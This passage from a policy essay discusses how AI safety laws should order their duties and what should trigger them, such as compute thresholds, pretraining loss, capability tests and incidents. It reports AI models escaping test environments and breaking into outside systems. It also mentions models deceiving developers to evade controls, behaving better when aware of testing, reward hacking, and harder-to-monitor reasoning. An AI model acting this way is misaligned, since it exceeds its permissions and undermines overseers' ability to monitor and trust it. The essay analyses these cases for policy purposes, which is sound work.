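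The result can change when one duty depends on another. Suppose a legislature wants mandatory testing to start 18 months after the law passes, and test designers need six months of findings from evaluators working inside companies. The evaluators must then start by month 12. If hiring and vetting them takes nine months, recruitment has to begin by month 3. If it begins a month late, both duties start a month late. With a constant monthly chance of the capability arriving and a median of 24 months, the delay adds 0.29 of a month to the expected uncovered period for the evaluators' duty and 0.41 for testing, so a drafter who considered only the evaluators' duty would miss more than half of the total increase.

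Duties start in a different order from the work on them. For example, a testing duty may take effect near the end of the schedule but need funding in the first month.

### Six duties in order

The preparation times in this table are rough judgments for a law that has already passed.

| Duty | Preparation | Cost if premature | What later duties gain from it | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
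| Whistleblower protection | Weeks | Almost none | Warnings that companies would not volunteer | Any, sometimes before it happens |
| Incident reporting | A few months | Low, since no incident means no report | Knowledge of which dangers to test for | Mostly repeats of earlier harm |
| Published risk assessments | About six months | Paperwork | Claims for evaluators to check | Any the company foresees |
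| Outside evaluators inside companies | Most of a year | Staff time, risk of leaks | Verified facts, material for tests | Includes permanent harm |
| Mandatory testing | A year or more | Delayed releases, tests of the wrong thing | Grounds for blocking a model | Includes permanent harm |
| Power to block training or release | Months for an emergency power, longer for routine use | Low while unused, very high if misused | Nothing further | Mainly permanent harm |

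Whistleblower protection should start first because a legislature can enact it without building anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A protected employee could have taken such a warning to the state. However, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

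Incident reporting can start almost as soon, but reports come only after an accident, so they mainly help prevent later ones. Published risk assessments cover accidents that haven't happened yet, though they contain only what the company believes or is willing to write down. Under SB 53 and RAISE, regulators receive summaries of some assessments without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find that regulators have no independent way to verify those summaries.

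That is the argument for bringing in outside evaluators soon afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Finding enough evaluators is difficult, so a sensible first stage would cover only the few companies at the frontier.

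The power to block a model is the hardest of the six to schedule because it takes the longest to do well, yet it is the only one that can directly stop a permanent harm. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) still prefers a government with this power to companies that judge their own risks. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today, with little setup time.

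The drafter can split the regulator's power over models into two parts that start at different times. An emergency power, which could start within months, would let the regulator halt one model for a few weeks after a serious incident or an evaluator's warning. The order would lapse unless the regulator justified it. Routine approval of every frontier model would wait until reliable tests exist.

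### Models used only inside a company

Any of these duties can fail to serve its purpose if it starts at the wrong point in a model's life. Product law usually applies when a company sells something. But an AI developer can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a duty that starts at release does not cover that internal use.

Internal models can also be more dangerous than the versions customers see. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code or launch training runs. The same systems may help build the next generation. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump,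 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All of these incidents happened during testing and involved no customers.

The existing laws cover internal use unevenly. SB 53 and RAISE define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. But both laws require large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. They also require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, though neither defines that term. A model that engineers retrain daily can change a lot between quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system assessed in January that changes substantially by March, in steps that the company considers too small to disclose.

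In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose models calls for risk management throughout a model's life, but the detailed report on a model is due only when the provider places it on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models would count as placed on the market once a company builds them into a working system, though that reading is untested. The gap is clearer in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would prohibit non-compliant deployment but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful model internally for years without breaching that prohibition.

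The early duties should start when a developer trains a model and when it first uses the model internally. The start of a large training run is easier to date than the start of "extensive" use, because a developer can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly placed threshold could burden ordinary research. Limiting the duties to new frontier models avoids most of that problem. A register of developers, which RAISE has and SB 53 lacks, shows the regulator whom to ask, though not which models they are running.

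### The orders chosen so far

The AI Act phases in its bans first, then its duties on general-purpose models, and finally its duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Recital 179* page gives the legislators' reasons. They put the bans first because they considered the risk from the banned practices unacceptable and wanted the bans to influence civil cases before the enforcement system was complete. They brought forward the duties on general-purpose models because the technology was developing and being adopted quickly.

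This order does fairly well on the four questions. Firms need little preparation to stop doing something, and high-risk uses can wait longer because their harms are easier to undo. The order was weakest on preparation, because the rules on national authorities and certification bodies applied only from August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due. Delays in setting up the authorities then became one of the reasons for postponing those duties.

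California started with disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency first, to build the evidence for later regulation. The law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also present incident reports as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment. Disclosure and incident reporting are the right duties to start with, but SB 53 schedules no stricter duties to follow them, so adding any would require another bill. Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

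The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has no stages at all. It describes four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
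- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. It has no dates or penalties, and no provisions for protecting whistleblowers or blocking a model. But it covers training, and it calls for outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not require. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For a drafter, the accord is mainly useful as preparation, because companies that hire auditors and set up board committees now will need less time when a legislature makes these steps compulsory.

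### Amodei's five principles

The fullest proposal from a company leader came two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation with five elements. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, and limits tied to capability would hold back models whose safety lagged behind their capabilities.

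Amodei does not give dates for these elements. The September essay put embedded evaluators first, followed by coordination among companies and between governments, though it allowed the steps to overlap. The answers to the four questions mostly support that order. Without someone inside the company, a regulator could hardly tell whether a new model was helping to build the next one, so the waiting period depends on the evaluators.

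The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models lead to loss of control and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would delay it by 84 days in all. His main objection is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do.

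That calculation assumes that all progress stops during the wait, but researchers can carry on with the previous model. Lifland's simulation gives smaller figures. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the take-off, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

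Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when the dangerous capability arrives, since other research continues.

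A short wait is worth most when someone uses it to examine the model, and fourteen days leaves little time for that. The waiting period should start once evaluators are in place and last as long as they need.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. From the other direction, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic, and Scientific American found sceptics who read the company's earlier call for a slowdown as business strategy. But Lifland, who disagrees with Amodei on much else, supports the risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, so those three duties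 are the strongest candidates for an early start.

### Power plants and chemicals

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, shows how staging works when the later stages do arrive. It limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in two phases. The first began in 1995 and covered 263 generating units at 110 plants, chosen because they were large and dirty. The second began in 2000, tightened the limits and extended them to more than 2,000 units. Each plant needed a tradable permit for every ton it emitted. The fine for each ton without a permit was $2,000, more than ten times the price of a permit in the early years.

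The monitoring duty took effect before the limits did. First-phase units had to install continuous monitors by November 1993, more than a year before their limits began. Most other units had to install them by the start of 1995, five years before their limits. When the second phase began, officials already had years of hourly data on nearly every plant.

Companies also cut more than they had to. In 1995 the participating units, including some that had joined early, emitted 5.3 million tons but held permits for 8.7 million. They could save unused permits for the stricter second phase, and because that phase was certain to come, they cut more in the first. AI duties have no equivalent of a saved permit. AI regulators also have no instrument as good as a chimney monitor, so early reporting and evaluators matter more.

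Congress anticipated that utilities might move production from plants covered in the first phase to plants that were not, and required them to account for this. A law that covers only released models creates a similar incentive for developers to keep their strongest models in-house.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. To keep selling a substance they made or imported, companies had to register it with safety data. For substances already in use, the deadlines depended on tonnage and hazard.

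| Deadline | Substances, by amount per company per year |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 tonne or more if known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm |
| 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

Tonnage was a rough substitute for exposure, much as training compute is a rough substitute for capability. The hazard rule compensated by putting the most dangerous substances in the first group even in small quantities. An AI law could similarly start with models above a compute threshold, plus smaller models built for dangerous work such as designing viruses.

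By 2018 companies had registered about 21,500 substances, but data quality was a recurring problem. The law originally obliged the EU's chemicals agency to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and in 2020 the Commission raised this to 20%. Disclosure supports later duties only if someone has time to check it, and the quarterly summaries under SB 53 could easily have the same problem.

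### When the first stage becomes the last

The main objection to starting with light duties is that the heavy ones may never follow. Once a legislature has passed an AI safety law, the pressure to act subsides, and companies can cite their compliance as proof that nothing more is needed. The Trump adviser David Sacks treated even the voluntary accord as though it had finished the job, in Basu's account, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". REACH exempted polymers, the main ingredient of plastics, from registration until the Commission could propose a practical way to select the risky ones. They were still exempt in 2025, eighteen years after the law took effect.

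Amendments can also weaken a light stage before it becomes law. A California State Assembly committee's list of changes to SB 53 includes cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from whistleblower protection, and counting some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. The last change makes the law less useful as a source of evidence, because reports of near misses are often the most useful.

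The best way to protect the later stages is to enact them in the same law as the first, with their content and dates. Congress approved both phases of the Acid Rain Program in 1990, so the second did not need another vote ten years later. Dates set in law can still change. The EU postponed the high-risk duties it had enacted this way, though it had to pass a new regulation to do so. Under SB 53, by contrast, those who want testing must win a new vote.

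Stating what the first stage is for also helps. If a law specifies that incident reports and evaluators' findings will determine the content of the tests, and requires the regulator to publish draft tests by a certain month, people can see when the regulator fails to act. Companies already subject to a duty may also want it applied to their rivals. Anthropic, for example, accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily and asked governments to require them of other frontier companies.

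A federal law could make a stage of light duties permanent nationwide by barring states from going further. Amodei argues that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

If a bill enacts the heavy stages at the outset, opponents will fight the whole package. SB 1047 failed, while the milder SB 53 passed. If a drafter has the votes only for disclosure, a disclosure law is better than nothing. The drafter should accept smaller fines before giving up coverage of internal models or reports of near misses, because a later legislature can easily raise a fine but cannot recover evidence that nobody collected.

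## Choosing what starts a duty: a date, a measurement or an event

A legislature that has decided the order of its duties must still specify what starts each one. It can set a calendar date or a *trigger*, a measurement or event that starts the duty regardless of the date. Triggers appeal to drafters who distrust forecasts, because a duty tied to a capability can start when the capability appears, whether that is in 2027 or 2035. But a trigger works only if someone notices in time that it has been met.

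A drafter can compare dates, measurements and events by asking whether anyone can measure the condition, how late it would start the duty, whether companies can manipulate it, and who decides whether it has been met.

| Starting condition | Can anyone measure it? | When does it fire? | Can a company game it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Yes | At a time unrelated to the danger | No, but it can lobby for a later date | The legislature, in advance |
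| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's records | Before training ends | Yes, by getting more from each operation | Developer reports, regulator can check |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes, from accounts and computing bills | Often after the year ends | Somewhat, through company structure | Accountants and the regulator |
| Pretraining loss | Within one company, yes | After pretraining, before release | Easily | Developer, unless auditors have access |
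| Capability evaluation | Roughly | After training, often close to the danger | Yes, by testing weakly | Usually the developer |
| Incident | Yes, if someone reports it | After the danger exists | Yes, by concealment | Developer first, then the regulator |

### How much warning a trigger gives

Suppose a model reaches a dangerous level in month T, and a developer meets the trigger w months earlier. This *warning interval*, w, is followed by a detection lag of d months before officials know, and then by a compliance period of c months. The duty starts in month T − w + d + c, so

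uncovered period = max(0, d + c − w).

With six months of warning, two months to detect the trigger and six to comply, the uncovered period is two months.

Faster progress shortens the warning interval, because the law sets the trigger a fixed distance below the dangerous level and developers cross that distance sooner. At twice the pace, six months of warning become three, and the uncovered period grows from two months to five. A calendar date does much worse. If a duty starts at month 30 and the danger arrives at month 24, the duty is six months late. At twice the pace, the danger arrives at month 12 and the duty is 18 months late.

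The interval can also be negative. If the trigger is an accident that happens four months after the capability appears, w is −4, and those four months add to the uncovered period.

### Training compute

AI laws often use compute thresholds, largely because a developer plans its computing budget before training and can test the finished model only afterwards. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

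In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added in a post that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). SB 53's broad way of counting therefore does not by itself put these models over the 10^26 threshold.

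The effect on SB 53 depends on whether a duty attaches to the model or to the company. The table's example is a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations by a company with revenue above $500 million.

| Duty in SB 53 | If the company has trained another model above 10^26 | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Applies, but need not cover this model | No duty |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | No duty | No duty |
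| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No duty for this model | No duty |
| Report critical safety incidents | No duty for this model | No duty |
| Protect whistleblowers on safety staff | Applies | No duty |

Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, are above it and several Opus models are below. If so, Anthropic is in the middle column, and SB 53 did not require it to publish a risk assessment or report an incident for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic publishes much of this material anyway, but the law was meant to require it.

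The right-hand column may matter more later. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. SB 53 would then impose nothing on that developer, however large its revenue.

The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's, so the Act probably still covers many of the Claude models that SB 53 does not. Below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, the extra duties for systemic risk no longer apply automatically, but the provider must still document the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. SB 53 gives California officials no such power.

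Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower the American threshold to 10^25 operations, which would help for a while. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer techniques make training about three times as efficient, so a model of the same quality would now take about 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, such a model would fall below 10^25 in about two years. The inputs are guesses, but as training improves, increasingly capable models will fall below any threshold fixed in operations.

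A law can also broaden what it counts. The AI Act's preamble counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such rules stop a developer from avoiding duties by doing the expensive work in one model and selling another, but they don't cover a small model that is simply well trained.

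Compute is still useful as a first filter because it takes little effort to check. It should trigger duties that are easy to meet, such as registering a model and testing it, and heavier duties can then depend on the test results.

### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes a measure closer to capability. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's proposal is for an industry standard, but a legislature could use the same measurements to trigger a duty.

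Loss is useful because it summarises broad ability in one number, keeps falling after benchmarks saturate, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also signal abilities that nobody has a test for. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

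Published figures show how uncertain the warning interval is. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the pace METR measured over the previous nine months, 0.156 a year, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about 17 months and 0.68 in about 28. Even if officials detected a trigger at 0.732 immediately, a duty that took effect six months later would start well before the danger at the slow pace, but two to three and a half months after it at the fast pace.

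机器之心 sets out Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit, with figures from Anthropic. The most damaging is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, yet scored 149. A limit on loss between those values would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

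Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit based on loss, because they can make the loss worse with almost no harm to the finished product. They could change how training winds down, add a second objective, or leave the test text in a slightly unfamiliar format. But customers pay for what the product can do, so a developer who wanted a model to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors can catch lies more easily.

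The last objection is that capping pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. This may be more dangerous, because a flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Against this, OpenAI finds that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve as well. Neither side has enough data to settle the question.

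Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because it is averaged per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Davidmanheim warns that a single per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion, provided everyone uses the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests starting with changes within one company's family of models, which need no common scale.

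Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily assemble a shared test text. They worry more about gaming. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its measured perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

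They also point out that under a cap on loss, researchers keep finding better training methods that their company is not yet allowed to use. These methods pile up, so capability can jump when the cap rises, and the next trigger would then give very little warning. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits on loss, preferably alongside limits on research into better methods, because time gained now is valuable even if some of it is lost later.

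For binding law, the case for using loss as an early warning is stronger than for using it as a limit. Kaplan wants to keep it as a warning, combined with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. The law could require a developer to notify the regulator and admit evaluators after a sharp drop in loss. If the drop turned out to mean little, the requirement would have done little harm.

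### Capability tests and company frameworks

The most direct trigger is a test of the dangerous ability. Many frontier companies have policies built on *if-then commitments*, which require a company to apply specified safeguards if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Sixteen companies made frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that the approach suits people with very different beliefs about the speed of AI progress, because the safeguards aren't required until a model reaches the threshold.

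*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a test that simulates much of a biological attack. Novices attempt a sequence of the attack's steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. That is close to what a regulator wants to know, but the test takes much longer than a multiple-choice one, which lengthens the detection lag.

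Companies have sometimes applied safeguards when tests were inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4, including filters aimed at weapons questions and tighter security against theft. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also without definite evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

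These cases are the best evidence that an if-then rule can take effect before anyone has proved the danger. The rule worked because the company had to apply safeguards unless it could show they were unnecessary. If the rule had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, the safeguards would not have started in May.

The same companies have revised their rules when compliance became difficult. Eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy originally promised a pause if safeguards were not ready, but in February 2026 the company replaced that promise with more flexible commitments, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued.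 That is a reasonable concern for a single company and a strong argument for a law that applies to all of them.

SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and follow their published frameworks, so a developer that breaks its commitments can be penalized. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A statute with firmer triggers would specify the capability and the consequence, and would let someone other than the developer judge the results.

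Even an independent judge needs tests that work. Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governance proposals give them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains why the problem gets worse as models improve. Companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities lie below some upper bound, which a saturated test can no longer establish. The essay suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics. These stay difficult for longer, but failing to prove a theorem is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a virus.

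Under a "cannot rule out" rule, running out of tests would start the duty, which gives developers a reason to pay for better ones. A "must prove" rule would instead delay the duty indefinitely if tests ran out.

### Company size and research spending

Revenue is easy to measure and hard to fake, and a revenue threshold spares small firms. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a company can build a powerful model before it has many customers. A revenue threshold can also start duties late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in June 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

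Research computing may be a better company-level measure. It includes the experiments behind a model as well as the final training run, so a company with a small final run can still have an enormous total. Kaplan, while playing down training compute as a measure of capability, calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

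software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If computing also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%, and that this favours rules on research computing. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on the exact equation.

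A threshold on total research computing would still cover a developer that kept every training run below 10^26 operations, and a regulator can check the total against chip purchases and cloud bills. Because the threshold applies to the company, it suits duties such as whistleblower protection and embedded evaluators, but it cannot identify which model is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power, what share of AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The share of research done by AI would be a natural trigger for Amodei's proposed waiting period, once embedded evaluators can check it.

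### Incidents

An incident is the most politically persuasive trigger, but it usually comes later than a date or a measurement would. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger was no longer hypothetical. By then the capability had existed for some time, and a duty triggered by the break-in, with a six-month compliance period, would not have applied in full for at least another six months.

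If an incident triggers a duty, the definition of "incident" determines how late the duty starts. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Drafters can make a duty start earlier by counting near misses, such as a model entering an outside system without permission.

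A predicted large harm can also trigger a duty. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic would let the government block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that only the Commerce Department could in effect stop a model. An official would have to predict harm on this scale, and a developer could dispute the prediction in court. Without a rule for what to do when the prediction is uncertain, the government may not use the power until the harm has occurred.

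Incidents work best as triggers for duties that need no compliance period. The emergency power to halt one model for a few weeks is the clearest example, because the regulator can prepare everything in advance and the developer only has to stop the model.

### Two banking triggers

Banking regulators have used numerical triggers for decades. In 1991, after American regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, Congress created *prompt corrective action*. It obliges regulators to act when a bank's capital, which absorbs losses, falls below set ratios. In the 2000s, one test classed a bank as undercapitalised if its total capital was below 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The bank then had to limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity fell to 2% of total assets, regulators generally had 90 days to close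 the bank or take control of it.

The ratios are public and the consequences largely automatic, so the system does well on measurement and on who decides. The law was meant to prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund, but the system still acted too late in the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2011 that every bank that went through the process for low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, those losses were comparable to those from banks that failed without going through the process.

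The delay occurred because a bank's reported capital falls only when the bank recognises its bad loans, some time after they go bad. Other signs, such as heavy lending to one sector, appeared earlier. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices. Regulators also told the GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. A harm-based AI trigger has the same weakness as the capital ratio, because it registers damage only after the behaviour that caused it.

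The *countercyclical capital buffer*, which the Basel Committee of banking regulators agreed in 2010, was meant to act earlier. Regulators raise banks' capital requirements while credit is booming and lower them in a downturn. The guide is the *credit gap*, the amount by which the ratio of private credit to GDP exceeds its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at a gap of 10. In between,

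buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

When the pandemic reached Europe and America in early 2020, only about a dozen jurisdictions had a positive buffer in force, most of them in Europe and several at 1% or less. The United States, Japan, Italy and Spain had none. One reason was that the credit boom before 2008 had pulled up the long-run trend used in the guide, so the gap stayed negative for years afterwards in many countries. Britain had a 1% buffer because its regulators used their judgment to raise it despite a negative gap.

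The notice period also delayed the buffer increase. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced an increase to 2% that would take effect a year later. The pandemic came after three months, and the Bank cut the buffer to zero instead. Germany had announced its first buffer for July 2020 and cancelled it before it took effect. In the terms of the trigger formula, Britain had a compliance period of 12 months and a warning interval of three, which left nine months uncovered. No credit statistic could have predicted a virus, so the episode is a poor test of the gap as a forecast, but it does show that the notice period was too long for a sudden shock.

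### False alarms and misses

A trigger can start a duty when there is no danger, or fail to start it when there is. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The cost rule for start dates carries over. If a false alarm costs C_false, a miss costs C_miss, and the danger is real with probability p, starting the duty is worthwhile when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the duty should start once p exceeds about 9%.

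Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A test correctly flags 45 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 32% of the flagged models are dangerous. Acting on a flag is still right, even though about two in three are false alarms, because 32% is well above the 9% threshold for acting. If a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, the threshold would be 50%, and acting on this test alone would be a mistake.

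The trigger should therefore depend on the duty. An unnecessary incident-reporting system costs little, but needlessly blocking a release can make a company lose its lead. Anthropic's draft bill defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks objects that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable for any fixed number, since computing gets cheaper and ordinary firms will eventually cross it. But a higher number would miss more of the efficient frontier models that Kaplan describes. The AI Act provides a way to correct false alarms by letting a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

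### A trigger with a backstop date

If a trigger never fires, a duty that depends on it never starts. A *backstop date* prevents such a miss by setting the latest date on which the duty begins. The usual formula is "trigger or backstop date, whichever comes first". But if a developer meets the trigger a month before the backstop date and then gets six months to comply, the duty would start five months after the backstop date. The law should therefore say that the duty starts on the backstop date or at the end of the compliance period, whichever is earlier.

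We can estimate the value of this combination by assuming, as before, a constant monthly chance that the capability arrives and a median of 24 months. We also assume a trigger with six months' warning, a two-month detection lag and a six-month compliance period. If the trigger's condition already holds when the law starts, the detection lag runs from that day.

| Design | Expected uncovered period |
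|---|---|
| Date only, month 30 | 9.9 months |
| Date only, month 18 | 4.0 months |
| Trigger that misses 30% of the time, backstop at month 30 | 4.1 months |
| Trigger that misses 10% of the time, backstop at month 30 | 2.5 months |
| Trigger that misses 30% of the time, backstop at month 18 | 2.1 months |

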